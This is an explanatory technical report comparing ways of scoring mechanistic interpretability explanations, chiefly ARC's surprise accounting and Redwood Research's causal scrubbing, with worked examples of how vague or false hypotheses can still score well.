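The value of an observation depends on what else the explanation contains. ARC doesn't score the AND/OR pattern without the NOT pattern, but by the same rules it wouldn't help on its own. If the NOT gates are random, they scramble any relationship between the two halves, so the total would be 8 + 106.25 = 114.25 bits, which is worse than the total from noticing only the final gate. A researcher who kept only observations that substantially lowered the total by themselves would therefore never get it down to 23 bits.

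The best explanation here amounts to a proof, but an explanation doesn't have to be a proof to reduce the surprise. Knowing only that the final gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise without proving anything about any particular input.

In this example we knew the circuit's behaviour before explaining it, but nobody can check every input to a large network. Hilton suggests starting from a claim that sampling makes plausible, such as "the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs". The 23-bit explanation is probably still the best explanation of that weaker statement, and from it we can see that the output is TRUE on every input. Similarly, we could explain why a model rarely does something dangerous in tests, then use the explanation to estimate how often it would do so elsewhere.

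### How low should the total go?

ARC compares the 23-bit total with how many bits of optimisation went into producing the behaviour, to help judge whether there is a shorter explanation. Choosing one of 2ⁿ equally likely options takes n bits of optimisation.

ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, making the bottom half its negation, and joining the two with an OR. A random circuit would have left 23 more binary choices open: seven gates and 14 possible NOT gates in the bottom half, whether the final gate's two inputs match, and whether that gate is an OR. The explanation's total surprise is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

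ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, uses this comparison as its standard for full understanding. Someone fully understands a network's performance if their estimate of it has a total surprise as low as the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. That number is hard to know for a trained network, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights. An explanation with a total surprise above that limit must contain coincidences that training didn't produce, so it has probably missed some structure.

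An accurate estimate can still fail this standard. Wu's transformer has about 8,500 parameters, and Wu takes the surprise budget to be roughly in line with that number. If the network would work just as well with slightly different weights, training didn't have to select them so precisely, and the budget is smaller. Wu had not done the full accounting but strongly suspected that the estimator was over budget. The estimator calculates thousands of intermediate quantities from the weights, and any result that the explanation gave no reason to expect adds surprise. One possible remedy is to predict the distribution of each result beforehand and count only the difference between the prediction and the calculated result as surprise.

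### Memorised facts and lookup tables

Some behaviour has no deeper explanation. Suppose someone decides the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and a network learns them all. With no explanation, the total is 1,000 bits, because each correct answer is a 1-bit surprise. A table of the answers removes all the surprise but takes 1,000 bits to write down, so the total stays the same. No explanation can lower it, and ARC therefore accepts the table as good enough.

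Now suppose the answers follow a rule that the network has learned, and describing how it uses the rule takes 50 bits. The table is still correct and still takes 1,000 bits, but it is no longer a good explanation. The score can therefore distinguish memorising from generalising without anyone deciding in advance which the network is doing.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, gives the example of a language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons for this pairing lie in political history, not in the model, so an explanation of the model has to take the pairing as given. The post raises the concern that the same reasoning might also let an explanation take as given that "the model behaves nicely when asked to", which is the kind of fact that ARC most wants to explain.

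A researcher who has since returned to ARC replied to the post in 2026 that no sharp line is needed between facts that can be taken as given and facts that must be explained, because simpler facts are preferable. A tiny set of parameters represents the link between "Barack" and "Obama". The claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so taking it as given would save nothing. The researcher added that ARC once expected to take some regularities inside a formal system as given, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to take facts as given only when they come from real-world data.

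ARC hopes that an algorithm will find explanations by adjusting their free parameters to minimise total surprise while the network is training, but this is still a plan. A way to measure explanations doesn't by itself produce any, as a commenter on ARC's 2024 overview objected.

### Minimum description length

Statisticians have long used scores of the same form to choose between models of a dataset. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* states the minimum description length principle as choosing the model M that minimises C(M) + H(D|M), where C(M) is the complexity of the model and H(D|M) is the information still needed to specify the data D once we have the model.

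The Bayesian information criterion, which ARC describes as very similar to its own score, is a simple formula of this kind. Converted to bits, it equals (k/2) × log₂ n plus the surprise of the data under the fitted model, where k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of data points.

In reply to a reader, Hilton said that surprise accounting and minimum description length share a basic idea but apply it to different problems. Minimum description length selects a model to fit a dataset, while surprise accounting evaluates an explanation of an existing model.

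The Boolean circuit shows the difference. If the dataset is the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE, minimum description length would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. If the circuit can use only AND, OR and NOT gates, "x₁ or not x₁" would be enough. Either circuit describes the data in far fewer than 23 bits, but neither explains why the original circuit, with its two halves and scattered NOT gates, never outputs FALSE. The 23 bits are used to explain that particular circuit.

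## Does each score charge for the size of the hypothesis?

Surprise accounting penalizes an explanation for every fact it contains, but causal scrubbing doesn't. A researcher can make a hypothesis as large as they like without lowering its causal scrubbing score, and a hypothesis that claims almost nothing can easily reach 100%.

### The hypothesis that everything matters

Suppose a researcher uses the network itself as the interpretation graph, so that each of its nodes stands for the exact activation of the matching node in the network. Two inputs then count as equivalent at a node only if they give that node the same activation. The algorithm still makes every swap the hypothesis permits, but each swap replaces an activation with an identical one. The scrubbed network therefore behaves just like the intact one, and the score is 100%.

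An early commenter on Redwood Research's post called this the null hypothesis, because someone who knows nothing about a network has to assume that everything in it matters. Other formal frameworks also allow trivial explanations. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), every circuit has a "trivial interpretation", the circuit itself. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* notes that the entire network is trivially optimal for faithfulness and completeness, and cites a proposal to also judge circuits by their description length.

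A researcher can also rewrite the network as a lookup table before stating a hypothesis about it. For the three-digit network, a table with 1,000 rows and the correct one-line rule both score 100%. If each hypothesis treats the network as a single node, the two allow exactly the same swaps, though the table takes far longer to write down. For a network that never makes a mistake, the researcher can use an even emptier rewrite and replace the whole graph with the constant 0, because the graph includes the calculation of the loss and the loss is always zero.

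Redwood's researchers knew about these rewrites. They built causal scrubbing to check whether a given interpretation is faithful, "rather than expressing any a priori preference" among interpretations. Anyone who wants a short or illuminating explanation has to add that requirement separately.

### Size and specificity

The hypotheses above score well because they are vague, not because they are large. Redwood Research describes a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist", a list of swaps that the algorithm may not make. Each claim that a piece of information doesn't matter shortens the list, which allows more swaps that could make the network fail.

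The researchers made three claims about the bracket checker, covering which three attention heads inform the output, where the two counting heads get their information, and where the depth-checking head gets its information. The first and second claims together recovered 88% of the loss, and the first and third recovered 84%. All three together made the longest and most specific hypothesis, and it got the lowest score, 72%. No experiment could lower the score of the much shorter hypothesis that everything matters.

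Researchers can also enlarge a hypothesis by adding exceptions. When a simple version of the induction hypothesis did badly, Redwood's researchers allowed the induction head to draw on more pathways, and the score rose. They had good reasons for these changes and learned something about the network from them. But each addition made the hypothesis longer and ruled out more swaps, and the formula for loss recovered includes no penalty for the extra length.

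The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the hypothesis is. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis, making it gradually more specific, and watching how far the score falls. This works when each hypothesis refines the last. It doesn't help someone choose between two unrelated hypotheses if one scores 90% with a long list of exceptions and the other scores 80% with none. Redwood's researchers considered limiting how much each hypothesis could reduce entropy, but didn't develop the idea.

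### The Boolean circuit under causal scrubbing

ARC's Boolean circuit illustrates the difference between the two scores. The circuit always outputs TRUE because an OR gate joins two halves that are negations of each other. Neither Redwood nor ARC scored it by causal scrubbing, so the figures here are an original calculation. They are based on the assumption that the top half outputs TRUE on 50% of inputs, which means the bottom half does too.

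Suppose a researcher claims that the relationship between the halves is irrelevant, and so gives each half its own random input. Each half then outputs TRUE half the time, independently of the other, so both output FALSE a quarter of the time and the circuit outputs TRUE only 75% of the time. ARC also gets 75% when it estimates from the final OR gate alone, because that estimate leaves out the same correlation that separate resampling destroys.

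(The top half can't be TRUE on exactly half of the inputs, because a tree of AND and OR gates that uses each input once is always TRUE on an odd number of them. The closest a tree of this shape can get is 121 or 135 out of 256, which would change the 75% to 75.07%. In general, if the top half is TRUE on a share q of the inputs, the result is 1 − q(1 − q). If every gate in the top half were an AND and it had no NOT gates, it would be TRUE on one input in 256. The false claim that the halves are unrelated would then leave the output TRUE 99.6% of the time.)

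Three other hypotheses leave the output TRUE every time:

- **Neither half matters, and both take the same random input.** This is Redwood's default for irrelevant nodes that feed the same gate. Whatever the random input is, one of the halves outputs TRUE on it.
- **Everything matters.** The permitted swaps change nothing.
- **The halves are negations of each other.** Each half gets its own input, but both inputs must agree with the reference input on what the top half outputs. If that is TRUE, the top half outputs TRUE, and otherwise the bottom half does.

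We can't convert these results into loss recovered, because that formula divides by the difference between the shuffled loss and the intact loss. Every correct label is TRUE, so shuffling the labels has no effect and both losses are zero. The table instead gives the share of outputs that are TRUE, next to the total surprise of a comparable explanation.

| Claim about the circuit | Outputs TRUE after scrubbing | Total surprise |
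|---|---|---|
| Everything matters | 100% | 256 bits |
| Neither half matters, if both get the same input | 100% | 256 bits |
| The halves are unrelated, and the final gate is an OR | 75% | 107.25 bits |
| The halves are negations, because of the pattern of gates | 100% | 23 bits |

The first two claims include no facts about the gates, so they leave the surprise unchanged. The third does worst under scrubbing, but its total surprise is less than half of theirs.

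The last claim has a low total only because of the words after the comma. Suppose a researcher runs both halves on all 256 inputs and finds that they always disagree. Under causal scrubbing, this is enough to state the hypothesis and score 100%. Under surprise accounting, it counts as 256 coincidences of 1 bit each, so the total does not fall. The total falls to 23 bits only when the pattern of AND, OR and NOT gates accounts for the disagreement, and a causal scrubbing hypothesis has no place to record that pattern.

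Causal scrubbing tests which information about the input matters to a behaviour. None of it matters for this circuit, because the output never changes, and a researcher who expresses this by resampling both halves together gets a perfect score. But this doesn't explain why a circuit with such random-looking gates never outputs FALSE, which is the kind of explanation surprise accounting scores. For a neural network, the equivalent is explaining why these particular weights produce the behaviour.

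### How many explanations pass an intervention test?

If a test doesn't limit complexity, many different explanations might pass it. Two groups have since measured how many, using relatives of causal scrubbing.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is TRUE when exactly one of its two inputs is TRUE. They ran each possible circuit in the network with every other node and edge deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

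They also did the reverse, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They tried two of the many ways to build XOR from simpler gates and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places in total. They tested each match with interchange interventions. A researcher takes a variable's value from one input and inserts it into a run of the algorithm on another input, does the same with the corresponding activations in the network, and compares the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is how often the outputs agree. Unlike the swaps in causal scrubbing, interchange interventions are often supposed to change the output.

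As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

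These figures don't carry over directly to causal scrubbing, because deleting the rest of the network is an easier test to pass than resampling it. A small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why. Nodes A and B each copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is "A or B". Either node alone gives the right output when the other is set to 0. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help us decide between them, because they are equally small. Changing single nodes shows that neither circuit matches the real network. When X is 1 and we set A to 0, the real network still outputs 1 because of B, whereas the circuit containing only A outputs 0.

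Causal scrubbing would also catch this mistake. If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and a researcher claims that only A matters, causal scrubbing gives B its value from a random input. A quarter of the time, X is 0 and B is 1, so the network gives the wrong answer, and the score is 50%. The hypothesis that both nodes matter scores 100%. Causal scrubbing is therefore stricter than deletion about nodes that a hypothesis leaves out, but it doesn't penalise a hypothesis for including more nodes.

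*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different source of freedom. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers often train an alignment map, a function that translates the activations into a new set of variables. They then perform interchange interventions on the new variables and translate the result back into activations. Most researchers use only linear maps, but the theory behind the method doesn't require linearity.

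Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, if the map can be any invertible function. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it. It also assumes a countable set of inputs and a network with enough room for the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, the map can use information about the input and the later layers to produce whatever output the algorithm calls for. They describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

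They then trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" with the other person's name. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. A sufficiently complex map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random, untrained weights, even though these models can't do the task. Complex maps also reached over 80% on an untrained network for a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors.

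Linear maps behaved more sensibly, approaching a perfect match on the largest Pythia model only as the model learned the task. The complex maps also failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in their training data, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some bad explanations without any measure of size. But the researchers found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They point out that earlier work on probes, small models trained to read information out of a network, never resolved the same difficulty. One proposal was to score a probe by its description length.

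Causal scrubbing doesn't use an alignment map, but a researcher could build the same map into a hypothesis without any penalty to the score, because translating the activations into new variables and back again is a legitimate rewrite of the network.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that simply limiting the map's complexity isn't enough either. It used maps that rotate the activations and then apply a linear function to just two of the resulting dimensions. Even these could make a model appear to follow a nonsensical grammar rule, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The model's activations have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that pushes the verb towards the plural, but only the map connects them.

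The same thing happened with a rule that researchers had seriously proposed. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column, and a benchmark had suggested that Llama-3.1-8B might use a similar variable. Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the activations that seemed to control the carry. Inserting its value from a sum with no carry was supposed to turn 91 into 81, and interventions of this kind worked well. Yet deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model barely needed them. (Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the researchers treat this as strong evidence and not as proof.)

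### Plotting faithfulness against size

In practice, many researchers deal with size by reporting faithfulness at several circuit sizes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned this into a benchmark for methods that search for circuits. They first measure how strongly a model prefers the right answer to the answer for an altered version of the question. They then place a circuit on a scale much like loss recovered:

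faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is the strength of that preference. The empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. A search method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. One summary score is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards finding components that help the model answer correctly. Another is the area between the curve and 1, which is lowest when the circuits match the full model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

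The hypothesis that everything matters now sits at the far right of the graph, where every method gets a faithfulness of 1, so proposing it gives no advantage. This improves on a single percentage. However, the area depends mostly on large circuits, because circuits with more than half of the edges cover half of the horizontal axis. Suppose one method needs 1% of the edges to match the model and another needs 10%. The first circuit is ten times smaller, but the two areas differ by less than 0.1.

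Faithfulness also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* re-examined a well-known GPT-2 circuit for a name-completion task like the one above. The original paper had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Ablating individual edges instead of whole nodes, which fits the original hypothesis better, raised the median recovery to well above 100%.

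A circuit's size can be measured in more than one way. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, describes a count that weights each edge by how much of the component it comes from is in the circuit. Without a rule like this, a circuit that uses one neuron from a layer would count as being as large as one that uses the whole layer. The smallest circuit can also be hard to find. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of a three-node circuit that breaks if we remove any one node, but still works if we remove a particular pair. A search that removes one node at a time would stop at three nodes and miss the one-node circuit.

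More fundamentally, a circuit's share of the edges doesn't measure its description length. In a model with 1,000 edges, specifying which 10 are in a circuit takes about 78 bits, and specifying an arbitrary 500 takes about 995. Specifying all 1,000 takes no bits once we know that the circuit is the whole model. The largest circuit therefore has the shortest description, but it is a poor explanation because we would still have to understand the whole model.

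The curves don't measure how much of that work an explanation requires. They record which edges a circuit contains, but not what the researcher believes each part computes. A ten-edge circuit has the same size whether a short rule or a million-row table describes each node. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a measure called compositional description length, which counts two lengths. The first is the length of a description of the model's structure, which depends only on the model. The second is the length of a description of how to interpret the individual parts, which the paper treats as subjective because it depends on how hard they are to match with human concepts.

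## How can a false hypothesis pass causal scrubbing?

If a hypothesis is true, the network should perform as well on average after all the swaps the hypothesis permits as it did before. Causal scrubbing tests this prediction, but the prediction sometimes holds even when the hypothesis is false, so a false hypothesis can pass.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, made this point in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. He regretted that Redwood had presented the method as a test of hypotheses rather than as a way to derive a strong prediction that researchers can compare with the truth. He thought a failure was hard to explain away, because he couldn't see why the permitted swaps would harm a network that has the structure a researcher describes. He didn't know how to interpret a middling score.

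False passes are still a practical concern. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues names causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check a claim about a circuit.

### A case where the score works

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a 2023 post by Jérémy Scheurer and four co-authors, tests the method on small graphs that the researchers built, so they knew the correct explanation of each. One graph adds four digits, starting with two and then adding the others one at a time. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the graph might add the digits, and ran 10,000 scrubs on each.

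The correct order had a mean squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, because a + b equals b + a. Every other kind of reordering raised the loss, and hypotheses that got more of the steps wrong raised it further.

For example, suppose the graph starts by adding the first and second digits, but a researcher claims it starts by adding the first and third. The algorithm then preserves the total of the first and third digits and lets the second digit vary. This changes the graph's first sum, so the final answer is usually wrong.

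### Swaps that help as often as they hurt

The adding graph makes no mistakes, so a swap can't improve it. A network that does make mistakes is harder to test, because a swap might correct some of them. If the swaps lower the loss on some inputs and raise it by the same total amount on others, the average loss stays the same and a false hypothesis passes. Scheurer's team calls this cancellation.

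In the simplest example, the input is two bits and the right answer is their XOR. The graph is bad at this task because it just outputs the first bit. A researcher wrongly claims that it outputs the second bit. Causal scrubbing therefore preserves the second bit and picks the first at random, which makes the output random too.

| Input | Right answer | Graph's output | Error before scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
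|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after scrubbing. In the experiment, the measured error was 0.50 for the intact graph, 0.51 for the scrubbed graph and 0.50 for shuffled labels.

The difference of 0.01 could be due to chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes several ways to calculate error margins for experiments like this. With 10,000 runs, the simplest gives a margin of about 0.014 either way at 95% confidence. More runs would narrow the margin but wouldn't expose the false hypothesis, because the true averages are equal.

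The post counts this result as 100% of the loss recovered, but the percentage is strictly undefined, as it was for ARC's Boolean circuit, because the intact and shuffled losses are the same. A researcher who noticed this would realise that the graph does no better than chance, so there is little performance to explain.

The team's other example doesn't have this problem. The input is three digits followed by either +1 or −1, and the right answer is the sum of all four numbers. The graph computes the sum and then adds 2, so its answer is always 2 too high. A researcher claims the last number is irrelevant, so causal scrubbing replaces it with the last number from another input.

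A quarter of the time, this replaces +1 with −1, which lowers the output by 2 and makes it correct. Another quarter of the time, it replaces −1 with +1, and the error grows to 4. The other half of the time, the number and the error stay the same. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled labels, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

Whether the changes in error cancel depends on the graph's mistakes and on how the researcher measures them. Without the extra 2, the same swaps would raise the average error from 0 to 1. With the extra 2 and a squared error, the loss would rise from 4 to 6, because squaring gives more weight to the errors of 4. In either case, the researcher would see that something was wrong.

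### Looking at individual inputs

Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on individual inputs, and report that Redwood's researchers had started doing so. A commenter similarly suggested averaging the size of each change in loss, ignoring its direction. This average is 0.5 in the XOR example and 1 in the sum example, but would be 0 for the correct hypotheses.

Another commenter wanted to compare the outputs of the intact and scrubbed networks directly, which would reveal any input where they differ. The researcher could use a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, or keep the original loss function and treat the intact network's outputs as the correct labels.

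A third participant defended the average loss with a version of Chan and colleagues' objection that researchers would have to explain noise. Researchers may want to know why a model performs well so they can predict whether it will do so on new data, and understanding random noise wouldn't improve that prediction.

The critic also appealed to new data, but drew the opposite conclusion. A rule that hardly affects the average on one dataset could be crucial on another, and leftover memorised answers might do no harm on the test data but cause serious mistakes elsewhere. A researcher who ignores everything that averages out would miss both. The disagreement is about whether the parts that average out are noise, and causal scrubbing can't settle that with the average loss alone.

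Looking at individual inputs also helps researchers find rare errors. If an explanation is wrong on only 1% of inputs, the average score may barely change, and researchers often accept scores below 100% anyway. A random sample needs about 300 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly such errors can be detected. They used transformers that rank the items in a sequence, and an explanation that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. This happens less often in longer sequences, and the number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion. The complexity of the transformer did not affect this number.

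A researcher can find rare failures faster by testing more inputs like those that have already failed, but this makes the average look worse than it is. Asiaee corrects for this by giving less weight to the tests that the researcher has made more common, so the weighted average still estimates performance on the original mix of tests.

### Descriptions that the swaps can't tell apart

Sometimes a hypothesis passes because it is correct about what a part of the network computes but suggests the wrong method. For example, quicksort and mergesort both sort lists, but quicksort separates the numbers smaller than some chosen number from the larger ones and then sorts each group, while mergesort sorts two halves of the list and merges them. They are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they always give the same output for the same list.

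If a researcher treats the whole sorting procedure as one node and labels it "quicksort", the score will be the same whichever sorting method the network uses. Scheurer and colleagues found this easy to overlook when there is an obvious way to do the computation.

Shlegeris replied that causal scrubbing can distinguish the two methods if the researcher makes the hypothesis more specific by dividing quicksort into several nodes. Suppose the researcher claims that one node holds the numbers smaller than the first number on the list and another node holds the larger ones. If the network uses mergesort, each node instead holds half of the list, with small and large numbers mixed together. Causal scrubbing will then combine half of one list with half of another, and the result usually won't contain the right numbers.

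Two descriptions can also be equivalent on the test data but not elsewhere. Scheurer's team tested a graph that compares two digits between 1 and 9, using a hypothesis that described the comparison with a different formula. The graph and the hypothesis both had a loss of 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels. A commenter pointed out that the formulas agree only if both numbers have the same sign. All the inputs were positive, so the test couldn't detect the difference. Researchers who want to rely on an explanation outside the test data have to consider the worst-behaved mechanism that would give the same results on that data.

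The same problem arises when two features of the input usually occur together. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish between features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset, and that it hardly penalises a researcher for confusing two that are strongly correlated.

This happened with the bracket checker. The researchers' early hypothesis, in which two of the heads only count brackets, recovered 88% of the loss. But those heads also respond to whether the first bracket is an opening one, and adding this to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%. The researchers noted that they could not clearly tell from the 88% alone that they had left anything out.

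They found the improvement by looking at sequences where the two descriptions disagree, such as ")(()", which has equal numbers of brackets but starts with a closing one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations.

This remedy requires data in which the features differ, and the dataset may not contain any. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis that depends on a particular first name appearing at three positions in a text and a particular surname at three others. A large collection of web text probably contains only one such example. The algorithm can only replace that text with itself, so performance stays the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. To test the hypothesis, a researcher would have to write new texts with the same names.

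### Swaps that make the network better

Redwood's researchers found several cases where ignoring a relationship between parts of a network makes the network perform better. This improvement can hide a mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis. If ignoring a relationship could only make the network worse, causal scrubbing would reject any hypothesis that left out an important one.

**Leaking the answer.** One case is a guessing game. The network receives a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that is hard to predict without doing the calculation. It can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know". Half of the rounds are EASY and half are HARD, with different rewards:

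| Setting | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The network can't calculate hashes, so its guesses are right half the time. On average, guessing earns 0.5 in an EASY round but loses 5 in a HARD one. The best strategy is to guess in EASY rounds and answer "I don't know" in HARD ones, which earns an average of 0.25 per round.

Suppose a researcher claims that the network guesses in EASY rounds but knows the correct answer in HARD rounds. This claim is false, but causal scrubbing uses it to choose the replacement inputs. If the correct answer in a HARD round is 1, the algorithm looks for other inputs on which the network would output 1 according to the hypothesis. Half of these are HARD inputs whose correct answer is 1, and on these the network outputs "I don't know". The other half are EASY inputs on which the network outputs 1,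 which is the correct answer to the original question.

The scrubbed network therefore earns 10 in half of the HARD rounds and 0 in the rest, for an average of 5. In EASY rounds it makes its usual guess only half the time, so its average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall it earns (5 + 0.25) / 2 = 2.625 per round, more than ten times what the real network earns.

The researcher's hypothesis contained the correct answers, and the choice of inputs passed them on to the network. A careful researcher would be suspicious of such a large improvement, but a smaller leak would be harder to notice, especially if it made up for something the researcher had left out. Comparing outputs solves the problem here, because the real network never guesses in a HARD round, while the scrubbed network guesses half the time.

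A false hypothesis can pass if scrubbing reduces the network's noise. Suppose a network's output is the right answer plus two identical noise terms, each with a variance of 1. Together they add 4 to the mean squared error, because doubling a quantity quadruples its variance. If a researcher calls both terms irrelevant and draws them from separate inputs, they become independent and add only 2. The researcher could then overlook something that lowers the loss by 2 and still score 100%.

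Here the presumption of independence gives a wrong estimate. The variance of a sum depends partly on how its terms vary together, and sampling the terms separately removes that contribution.

Redwood's researchers saw a similar effect in the bracket checker. To test a claim about the head that checks nesting depth, they drew its input at each position from a different sequence, and recovered 77% of the loss. When they then split each of these inputs into parts and drew the parts from different sequences, the score rose to 84%, even though this made the hypothesis more specific, which would normally lower the score.

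The head treats a sequence as unbalanced if any position looks wrong. Up to 40 positions were drawn separately, so at least one often contained a stray sign of imbalance. Mixing parts from several sequences diluted these signs and improved the score, but the researchers decided that this improvement was not legitimate. Their hypothesis also allowed them to take the parts of each input from the same sequence, and doing so gave a score of 77%.

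**Removing inhibition.** Some parts of a network reduce the effects of others. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, "name-mover" heads copy a name to the output, while "negative name-mover" heads make that name less likely. Redwood Research suggests that a network might use such inhibition to limit a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the inhibition makes the network perform worse. If a researcher studies only those inputs, a hypothesis that leaves out the inhibition will exaggerate how much the rule contributes, which can hide the fact that the hypothesis also leaves out other helpful parts.

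Even comparing outputs may not reveal the omission. Suppose x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the right answer is x, and a network adds up three nodes that compute x, x and −x. A researcher's hypothesis mentions only the first node. By default, causal scrubbing gives the two omitted nodes the same random input, so their contributions cancel, every output is still x, and the hypothesis scores 100%. Drawing separate inputs for those two nodes would expose the mistake.

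### Claims about parts that have no effect

Causal scrubbing checks only the network's final output, so a researcher can claim almost anything about a part that doesn't affect it. In Redwood's three-digit network, suppose that node D doesn't use node C's activation. A researcher could claim that C computes whether x₃ is prime. The algorithm would then replace C's activation only with ones from inputs that match on whether x₃ is prime. These replacements wouldn't affect D, so the hypothesis would score 100% whatever C actually computes.

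To catch this, the researcher has to compare C's activation with its supposed meaning, which requires specifying or training a way to translate activations into values such as "prime" and "not prime". In the worst case, finding this translation is as hard as breaking encryption, for example when the network stores an encrypted version of a number and the researcher claims that it stores the number itself.

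Checking each step against the one before it can also miss flaws that causal scrubbing would catch. If a network computes the same result twice and averages the two copies, an explanation of only one copy can pass every stepwise check. Causal scrubbing would usually reject that explanation because it resamples the copy the explanation omits.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They compared more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid on ten simulated systems, from a gas to a computer processor, whose explanations are known. They also designed six small experiments, each with a subtly flawed explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy, which checks only the output, detected two of the six flaws.

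The team's own measure can compare intermediate values as well as outputs, and it disturbs the parts the explanation leaves out. It detected all six flaws, but missed two without those disturbances. In one of the two, an omitted variable affected the result through an XOR. Causal scrubbing also disturbs omitted parts, but like interchange intervention accuracy, it compares only outputs.

### Letting an adversary add detail

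Most of these failures occur because a researcher has left out a relationship that would change the score. Redwood's researchers therefore proposed letting an adversary add to the hypothesis whatever detail changes the score most. If nothing the adversary adds changes the score much, the hypothesis probably covers everything that matters.

Formally, the adversary writes a second hypothesis, and causal scrubbing tests the join of the two. The join allows a swap only if both hypotheses allow it, so it preserves every relationship that either includes. In the guessing game, the adversary can add the claim that the network distinguishes EASY from HARD rounds. Causal scrubbing can then replace each HARD input only with another HARD input, on which the network outputs "I don't know", and the average reward returns to 0.25.

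In his comments on the *Practical Pitfalls* post, Shlegeris reached the same idea by a different argument. If a hypothesis is true, any selection of the swaps it permits should be harmless. Causal scrubbing makes all of them at once, but a smaller selection can do more damage. He suggested also looking for the worst selection, which he believed was equivalent to letting an adversary choose the second half of a join.

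A member of Scheurer's team replied that testing the worst case would probably solve their cancellation examples. Neither side calculated the results, so the figures below were calculated for this report.

| Example | Intact | After scrubbing | Detail added by the adversary | After adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game (reward) | 0.25 | 2.625 | EASY and HARD rounds are different | 0.25 |
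| Two identical noise terms (loss) | 4 | 2 | Both terms come from the same input | 4 |
| Three nodes x, x and −x (loss) | 0 | 0 | The second node matters | 0.5 |
| XOR (loss) | 0.5 | 0.5 | The first bit matters if the second is 1 | 0.75 |
| Sum with an extra 2 (loss) | 2 | 2 | Any | 2 |

In the three-node example, a loss of 0.5 is as bad as shuffling the labels, so the score falls from 100% to 0%. In the XOR example, the adversary restores the first bit only on inputs where the second bit is 1, because the original graph is always wrong there. The average error on those inputs rises to 1, while the other inputs stay at 0.5. Restoring the first bit on every input would bring back the original graph, with its loss of 0.5.

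The adversary can't affect the sum. However it groups the inputs, replacing +1 with −1 is exactly as likely within each group as replacing −1 with +1. One swap removes an error of 2 and the other adds an error of 2, so the average never changes.

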